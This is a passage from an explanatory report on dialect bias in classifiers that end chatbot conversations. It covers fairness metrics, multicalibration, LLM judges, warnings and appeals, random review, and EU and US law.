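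Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define equal opportunity to mean that people who deserve a good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan, are equally likely to get it in every group. In a chat, the good outcome is being allowed to continue, so equal opportunity means that the false flag rate is the same in every group. Their general method needs only one threshold per group to achieve this.

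Hardt and colleagues' stricter standard, equalized odds, also requires equal miss rates. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) points out that separate thresholds may not achieve this, because moving one to fix false flags also changes the miss rate. To meet the standard, Hardt and colleagues choose randomly between two thresholds for some groups. Two identical messages could then have different outcomes by chance, which would be hard to justify to someone whose chat was ended. The method also limits every group to the accuracy of the worst-served one. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because poor classification then hurts the operator, who has a reason to improve it.

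Separate thresholds work well only if a dialect shifts all scores by a similar amount. When Surana chose a threshold for each identity, the error gap for comments mentioning white people fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points, and the gap for comments mentioning Muslims grew from 9.3 to 11.2. Most harmless comments already had low scores, but a few scored as high as real abuse, so no threshold can separate them from it.

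An operator could instead let the classifier abstain when its score is close to the cutoff. Surana found that leaving out the 30% of comments on which the ordinary classifier was least confident cut its overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. For comments mentioning white people, the error rate stayed at 14% or more no matter how many comments the classifier left out, because it was confident about many of its mistakes.

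### Why the measures of fairness conflict

Two common definitions of a fair classifier can be stated exactly. Let Y be 1 for an abusive message and 0 for a harmless one, let Ŷ be 1 if the classifier flags it, let S be its score between 0 and 1, and let G be the group. P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". False flag rates are equal if

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

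Scores are calibrated within groups if, for every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

When false flag rates are equal across groups, harmless users in one group are no more likely to be flagged than those in another. Calibration across groups means that a score of 0.8 indicates the same probability of abuse whoever wrote the message.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration usually conflicts with a version of equal error rates that uses average scores. That version requires harmless messages to have the same average score, h, in both groups, and abusive messages to have the same average, a. The reason takes only a few lines. If a share p of a group's messages is abusive, calibration makes the group's average score equal to p. The average is also made up of the abusive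 and the harmless messages, so

p = p × a + (1 − p) × h, which rearranges to p × (1 − a) = (1 − p) × h

If a and h are the same in both groups, this equation gives the same p for both, unless a = 1 and h = 0, which means the classifier never makes a mistake. An imperfect classifier can therefore meet all three conditions only if abuse is equally common in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a classifier can approximately meet the conditions only if it is nearly perfect or abuse is nearly as common in one group as in the other.

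Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar conflict for yes-or-no decisions. She studied COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Both statements were true, and Chouldechova's formula explains why:

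false flag rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − miss rate)

Here v is the share of flags that are correct. In her data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because p, the share who reoffended, differs between the two groups, their false flag rates must also differ if v and the miss rate are the same for both.

Suppose 5% of group A's messages and 10% of group B's are abusive, 80% of flags are correct in each group, and the classifier misses 20% of abuse in each. The formula gives false flag rates of 1.1% for group A and 2.2% for group B. An operator could lower group B's rate to 1.1% while keeping 80% of its flags correct, but the classifier would then miss 62% of the abuse in group B.

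An operator shouldn't use these results to excuse a gap between dialects. In the threshold example, the gap came from the scores alone and didn't require the groups to be abusive at different rates. Nobody has shown that AAE speakers abuse chatbots more often than other people do. Biased labels can also create an apparent difference in abuse rates. If 5% of messages in both groups are abusive, but annotators wrongly label 5% of group B's harmless messages as abusive, group B's rate will appear to be nearly 10%. A classifier perfectly calibrated to those labels will reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

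When rates differ, the choice of measure should depend on what a flag does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. Ending a chat is far less serious than detention, but it is also a penalty, so equal false positive rates seem more appropriate. For a flag that only sends a conversation to a reviewer, missed abuse may matter more.

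An operator can also equalize false positive rates by treating one group worse. In a simulation from the same work, one group had a false positive rate of 26.7% and the other 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold raised its rate to 26.9%, which made the rates nearly equal without helping anyone in the first group. By Chouldechova's formula, the share of the second group's positives that were correct would have fallen from 68.5% to about 54%. An operator should set a maximum false positive rate as well as a maximum gap between groups.

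### Multicalibration

Calibrating a classifier on all messages together can leave large errors within groups. The scores of Surana's ordinary classifier differed from the true share of toxic comments by an average of 0.013 overall, but by 0.095 for comments mentioning Black people and 0.144 for those mentioning Jewish people. This measure tends to be higher in small samples, so part of the difference may reflect the size of the groups. A standard correction, dividing every score by the same factor, didn't help.

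Multicalibration requires scores to be accurate within many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as AAE speakers, people discussing religion, and AAE speakers discussing religion. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea and proved that it is feasible if the groups are large enough. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, state the condition as

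|E[h(X) × g(f(X)) × (Y − f(X))]| ≤ α × τ

Here f(X) is the score of message X, h(X) is 1 if X belongs to the group, g is 1 if the score is in a chosen range, and E is the average over all messages. The formula averages the gap between label and score for the selected messages, and this average must be close to zero for every group and range. α sets how close it must be, and τ adjusts for the size and uncertainty of the group.

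Their algorithm, MCGrad, trains decision trees on each item's features and current score. The trees find groups of items whose scores are too high or too low, and the algorithm corrects those scores. Since one correction can cause an error elsewhere, it repeats the process until the scores stop improving on data kept out of training. Suppose only 10% of AAE messages with scores between 0.80 and 0.85 turn out to be abusive. The algorithm would move those scores toward 0.10, and Denise's message would fall far below the limit. Nobody has to define AAE speakers as a group in advance, as long as the features reflect the dialect.

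Most of the researchers behind MCGrad work at Meta, which uses it on hundreds of models. In live tests of 27 models, it did significantly better than a standard calibration method on 24. Those tests measured general performance, not how false flags varied by dialect. There are also tests on toxicity data, but *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) grouped comments by the identities they mention rather than by dialect.

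Multicalibration also doesn't guarantee equal false flag rates, even when groups send abusive messages equally often. If the classifier is worse at separating abusive from harmless messages in one dialect, even well-calibrated scores for that dialect will often be uncertain, and the share of harmless messages above the threshold can still differ between groups. The method would also preserve any mistakes in the annotators' labels.

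### Language models as judges

A conversational model that decides when to leave has no toxicity score to recalibrate, but an operator can ask it how confident it is in its judgment. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) did this with a model that judged which of two answers people would prefer. Its method, CaLLM, trained MCGrad on human preferences, using the judge's stated confidence and a numerical representation of the answers as inputs.

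The judge was known to be influenced by the order of the answers, their length, and whether a model from its own family had written them. Without being told about these biases, CaLLM reduced the errors linked to them by a median of 64%, 60% and 46% across five datasets. The judge's accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average. When the researchers told the algorithm which groups to check, the errors linked to length fell by about another third.

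The same treatment might work well for dialect because dialect is visible in the text. But CaLLM worked much less well with little data. The remaining error linked to answer order was 2.8% on a dataset of 73,900 comparisons and 13.4% on one with 709. An operator with only a few hundred labeled messages in a dialect may get little benefit, and the researchers warn that groups missing from the data may have no protection. Nobody seems to have published a test of the method on a model that judges whether users are abusive.

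*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* compared the internal activity of six models on African American English (AAE) and standard English versions of the same text, averaged the difference, and added it to a few layers while the models were running. This made the models more likely to prefer an AAE continuation of an AAE text, and the improvement was about twice that of the best alternative. But the experiment didn't test judgments of abuse, and a model that continues AAE more naturally may still misjudge the person writing it.

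Prompts are easier to change than a model's internal activity. But Chance and Chang found that, for reclaimed slurs, definitions in the prompt changed models' explanations more than their decisions.

### Who is less protected

Reducing false flags can leave the targets of abuse less protected. Surana measured how often a toxic comment mentioning women scored higher than a harmless comment that mentioned no identity. This happened 95% of the time with ordinary training and 85% with reweighting. For comments mentioning white people, the figure fell from 95% to 83%. Reweighting made the classifier less likely to treat the mention of a group as a sign of abuse, which helped harmless comments but also made real abuse about the group harder to detect.

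Surana couldn't reliably measure this loss for comments mentioning Black, Muslim, Jewish or gay people, because the test included fewer than 50 toxic comments about each group. An operator with similar data could show that a remedy had reduced false flags on comments mentioning these groups without knowing how much more abuse aimed at them it would miss.

An audit that counts only false flags would miss such losses. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system reads worst can look the most fairly treated, because the system rarely flags its speakers.

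A product may need one threshold for insults aimed at the chatbot and another for abuse of people, because missing an insult to the chatbot in a private chat usually harms no other person.

### Inferring a user's dialect or race

To use a separate threshold for AAE, the system has to know which messages are in AAE. Ignoring dialect and race doesn't prevent bias because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, other information can reveal a person's group. Here the message itself reveals the dialect, so a classifier can react to it without any record of race.

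An operator can set different thresholds for different dialects rather than for different races, since the bias depends mostly on how people write. The system can estimate each message's dialect and discard the estimate once the message is scored. This is less intrusive than asking users for their race or inferring it from their chat history.

An imperfect estimate can still help. In the threshold example, suppose the system recognizes the dialect in 80% of group B's messages, regardless of their scores. Group B's false flag rate would be about 1.2%, close to group A's 1%. But very short messages give little evidence of dialect, and a detector trained on one region's speech may fail in another. People whose dialect it regularly missed would benefit little, even if the average looked good.

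A higher threshold for AAE also gives abusive users a reason to imitate it, and some would probably do so mockingly. Multicalibration is less vulnerable to this than a fixed allowance for dialect because, with enough examples in the data, it can keep scores high for messages that combine AAE features with signs of real abuse.

The operator still needs to know people's groups to check whether any of this works. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) shows that when the true groups are unknown, estimated ones can put an upper limit on how unfair a model might be, and that correcting errors across the estimated groups can reduce errors across the real ones. The limit is only useful if the estimates are reasonably good. An operator could also pay people to report their own dialect, contribute conversations and label them. This would give it better labels and let it measure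 false flags by group without guessing the race or dialect of everyone else who uses the chatbot.

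## Warnings, appeals and review after a conversation is ended

Even a retrained and recalibrated classifier will wrongly flag some harmless messages, so an operator also needs ways to catch individual mistakes. The easiest safeguards to provide come before the chat ends.

### Before the chat ends

A useful warning quotes the message and names the rule. It gives abusive users a chance to stop and misjudged users time to copy their work. But it doesn't correct the classifier's error, so Denise would have to change how she writes or risk another flag. "This may break our rule on insults. Did we misread it?" is probably safer than "Abusive language detected", because an accusation can provoke swearing that triggers another flag.

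Asking that question also lets the user explain. Omar can say he was quoting a coworker, and Denise can say she was teasing. This corrects errors caused by missing context, but only if the reviewer can take the explanation into account. A classifier that scores one message at a time might flag Omar again for repeating the insult, so the conversational model or a person should judge his answer. An abusive user can invent an excuse, but in a private chat, believing it usually leads to no more than a few extra insults to the chatbot.

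An operator can also pause the chat for a few minutes instead of closing it. This gives an angry user time to calm down and lets a user the classifier misread return to the same conversation. But the misread user is still treated as if they had lost their temper, and with escalating timeouts like Auren's, each further misreading would lock them out for longer.

People may also find milder measures fairer. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) compared punitive moderation with restorative moderation, which aims to repair harm. Participants judged punishment at least as fair as restoration for illegal content, but less fair for legal content. Swearing at a chatbot is legal, so the result favors a pause over a ban, although the study was about social media.

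The last option before ending a conversation is to hand it to a member of staff. A person can read the whole exchange and may recognize teasing that the classifier missed, especially if they know the dialect. But they may also share the classifier's biases. A company running a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could hardly offer this to everyone, but a benefits office could.

### After the chat ends

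Social media users often get notices as vague as Denise's. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) notes researchers' concerns that platforms tell people too little about the rule they broke and whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

A word-weight classifier can give an exact reason for ending a conversation by listing the words that raised the score most. A conversational model can explain its decision in plain language, but the explanation may not give the real cause. Ensign and colleagues had Qwen write down why it left conversations, and they caution that such self-reports can be unreliable. Users who are given a reason know what to contest, although the reason alone doesn't reverse a mistake.

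AI companies currently offer more recourse to people who lose an account than to people whose chat is ended. A user whose chat Claude has ended can start a new one, edit an earlier message or send feedback. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) also mentions an email address for reporting harmful or biased output. None of these is a formal appeal, but Anthropic lets banned users request a review.

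If a reviewer finds that a chat was wrongly ended, reopening it may not be enough. The operator should also remove the flags from the account and delete any saved note that the user is hostile. If the mistake made a user late in filing a benefits claim, the benefits office should still accept it. These steps don't change the classifier, so it could wrongly end another of the user's chats the next day.

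### How appeals turn out

Nobody seems to have published figures on appeals against ended chats. The nearest evidence is about account bans and social media posts.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals, about 3.5% of the number of bans, and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, about 42,000 bans were wrong. If the people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. Many banned accounts may belong to spammers who open new ones instead of appealing, which would favor the lower figure, but some innocent people also give up without appealing.

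Appeals succeed more often on social media. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed through the platforms' own systems. Users can also go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six platforms. The table uses figures from its *Transparency Report* (2026) to show how often it disagreed with a platform in cases where it saw the content, from April 2025 to March 2026.

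| Platform's decision | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed content, all policies | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Removed content as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Removed content as harassment or bullying | 40 | 43% |
| Left up content reported as hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

These figures aren't error rates for all moderation, because people mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong. The suspension figure is especially uncertain. Of more than 14,000 requests to review a suspension, over 5,000 fell within the body's scope, but in most of those cases the platform didn't provide the content. The body then decides for the user by default, without judging the case. Someone appealing an ended chat would face the same obstacle if the operator hadn't kept the conversation or wouldn't share it.

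Appeals also take time, and winning one doesn't guarantee a remedy. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision. Its decisions aren't binding, although Courthouse News reported that Meta had carried out about 100 reversals by August 2025. In one case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech. The reviewers found that the user's post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok followed their recommendation to restore it and remove the strike against the account.

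### Who appeals, and whether it feels fair

Some people have more trouble with appeals than others. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are) examined the experiences of users who had lost content or accounts, including activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ people. It found loopholes in the automated appeals that left room for discrimination and fraud. The study focused on people who had lost access, so it can't show how common these problems are.

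Operators sometimes make appealing harder on purpose. *AppealMod* (2023) tested a system in a large Reddit community that asked banned users for more information before a moderator would read their appeals. Moderators saw only about 30% of the initial appeals but granted roughly as many as in a comparison group. So most people who dropped out probably had weak cases, but a small number of wrongly banned users could also have given up without noticeably changing the number of appeals granted.

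An appeal might also make a decision feel fairer, whatever the outcome. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness* cites a study by Ma and Kou in which YouTube creators associated fair moderation with having a voice in the decision. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal in an online experiment, reported in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision, to automation itself and to inconsistent moderation.

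This experiment gives an operator little reason to expect that adding an appeal form will restore trust. However, *AppealMod* points out that the cases were hypothetical and an appeal couldn't change the outcome, so the result doesn't show that appeals are useless. Denise might feel differently if an appeal reopened her chat.

### Why appeals are a poor sample

An operator could treat every successful appeal as a corrected label and retrain the classifier on those cases. However, people choose whether to appeal, and some groups may do so more often than others.

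Take the earlier example of 100,000 conversations per group under the three-flag rule. Suppose 30% of wronged users in group A appeal, but only 5% in group B do, because they expect machines to misread them and doubt that anyone will listen. Suppose also that 10% of abusive users in each group appeal.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations ended | 100 | 706 |
| Appeals from these users | 30 | 35 |
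| Abusive conversations ended | 90 | 90 |
| Appeals from these users | 9 | 9 |
| Share of appeals that should succeed | 77% | 80% |

Group B suffers seven times as many mistakes as group A. Even with perfect reviewers, though, the operator would find only 30 mistakes in group A and 35 in group B, and might conclude that the classifier treats the groups almost equally. If the operator retrained the classifier on successful appeals, it would have only 35 corrected examples of group B's speech out of a possible 706.

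Appeals from people whose chats were ended don't reveal abuse the classifier missed, and nobody else sees a private chat to report it. On social media, by contrast, other people can report a hateful post, and 39% of Appeals Centre Europe's eligible disputes asked for the removal of content a platform had left up.

#### Random review

Random review avoids these problems because users don't choose which conversations reviewers read. If reviewers read a random 200 of group B's 796 ended conversations, they should find about 177 harmless ones. This sample would estimate the share of wrongful endings to within about four percentage points. The labels would also cover conversations whose users simply restarted or left.

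Conversations that continued are harder to check. Only 10 of the 99,204 in group B are abusive, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Reviewers can instead read a larger share of the conversations that came close to ending. Suppose they read one in ten of those with two flags and one in a thousand of the rest. Each abusive conversation they find then counts as ten in the first set or a thousand in the second. With these weights, the operator can estimate both error rates and recalibrate the scores without treating the borderline cases as typical. If abuse is this rare, though, estimates of missed abuse will stay rough unless reviewers read very many conversations.

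An operator could also let a small random share of conversations continue after the third flag. The later messages might show that the user was joking, which a reviewer couldn't learn if the chat had ended at that flag.

### Bias, privacy and cost

Random review doesn't help much if reviewers make the same mistakes as the classifier. If reviewers mistook half of group B's wrongly ended conversations for real abuse, they would find 353 mistakes instead of 706, and the gap between the groups would look half as large. Using a language model as the reviewer is cheap but risky, because the models that Chance and Chang audited often misread reclaimed slurs.

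Human reviewers should see the whole conversation but not the classifier's score. At least one reviewer should know the user's dialect. An operator can test reviewers by adding pairs of invented conversations that differ only in dialect to their cases. If reviewers uphold more endings in the African American English versions, the review process is biased too.

Privacy is a harder objection. People tell chatbots about their health, sexuality and disputes at work, and conversations about identity or abuse are among those a classifier is likely to flag. People who appeal can agree to let a reviewer read the conversation, but people whose conversations are sampled at random haven't asked for a review. Asking their permission would respect their wishes, but the sample would be skewed again if people in group B agreed less often.

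Software can remove names before review, and the operator can limit how many conversations staff read and how long it keeps them. Software can also sort conversations without a person reading each one. Ensign and colleagues used a tool called OpenClio to help categorize 8,319 conversations that Qwen left, though these came from a public dataset. A model that sorts conversations may also misread dialect, so people would still need to check some of the results. Paying people to contribute their chats avoids the privacy problem, but they may not write the way other users do.

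The time needed for review is easier to estimate. The three-flag rule ended 986 conversations across both groups, 806 of them wrongly. Reading all 986 at five minutes each would take about 82 hours. If users of a consumer chatbot needed one minute to restart after each wrongful ending, they would lose about 13 hours in total, so reviewing every ending would take more time than it saved. If they lost four hours each time, as in the benefits example, the total would be 3,224 hours, and the review would be well worth it. Even for a consumer chatbot, reading a random 200 of the conversations would take about 17 hours and could prevent many later mistakes.

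### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that carry or store information from their users. Two articles in the adopted text from the Council of the EU resemble the safeguards described above, and they apply to different kinds of service.

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. A host that restricts a user because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must give "a clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must include the facts the host relied on, any use of automation, the rule in question and how to contest the decision. The duty covers suspending an account and ending the service "in whole or in part", if the host has the user's contact details.

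Article 20 applies only to online platforms, which are hosts that also spread users' information to the public, and it exempts most small companies. Platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months. They can't decide complaints by automation alone, and they must reverse a penalty if the complaint shows that the user's conduct doesn't justify it. Large platforms often fail to meet these requirements, and KPMG found that complaint handling was among the duties that most often received negative opinions in audits under the DSA.

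Article 17 can cover an ended chat only if the chatbot counts as a host. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is one because users expect it to store their prompts so they can return to old conversations. They cite Hacker and colleagues, who reject the label because the model, not the user, produces the text. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) also finds chatbots a poor fit for categories written for services that handle other people's content.

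If a chatbot counts as a host, closing a chat over an insult might count as ending part of the service. A company could reply that nothing has ended, since the user can open a new chat at once. Suspending an account is a much clearer case of ending service. The argument for requiring companies to give reasons when they close a chat is stronger for Claude now that ending chats is the main way Anthropic enforces its rule on cruelty.

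Article 20 probably doesn't apply to private conversations. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that prompts don't currently meet the requirement of public dissemination, although they think customized versions of ChatGPT that anyone can find and use usually do.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, but it did not designate the chat function in its own right (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* also reports that conversations remain largely outside the designation. The added duties, which start in January 2027, include assessing risks and giving approved researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine think one could argue that the chat function counts as a "related system". If it does, researchers might be able to request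 data on ended conversations.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, and its overview doesn't list them. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes ordinary ChatGPT conversations and states that users can challenge "certain" decisions under Article 20, but doesn't specify which. OpenAI counts warnings as service suspensions, so its suspension total doesn't show how many people lost access.

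### Disparate impact in the United States

American law offers limited protection to someone whose dialect a chatbot misreads. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing law, but most chatbot conversations don't involve jobs or housing. A benefits office that receives federal money must comply with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids racial discrimination. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court held that private individuals can't sue under Title VI over disparate impact alone, which left enforcement to federal agencies.

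In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI. The repeal applied to organizations the department funds, and other agencies have issued their own rules. State laws vary, but wherever a claim is possible, a user would still need evidence that the chatbot cuts off one racial group more often, and no company has published figures on this.
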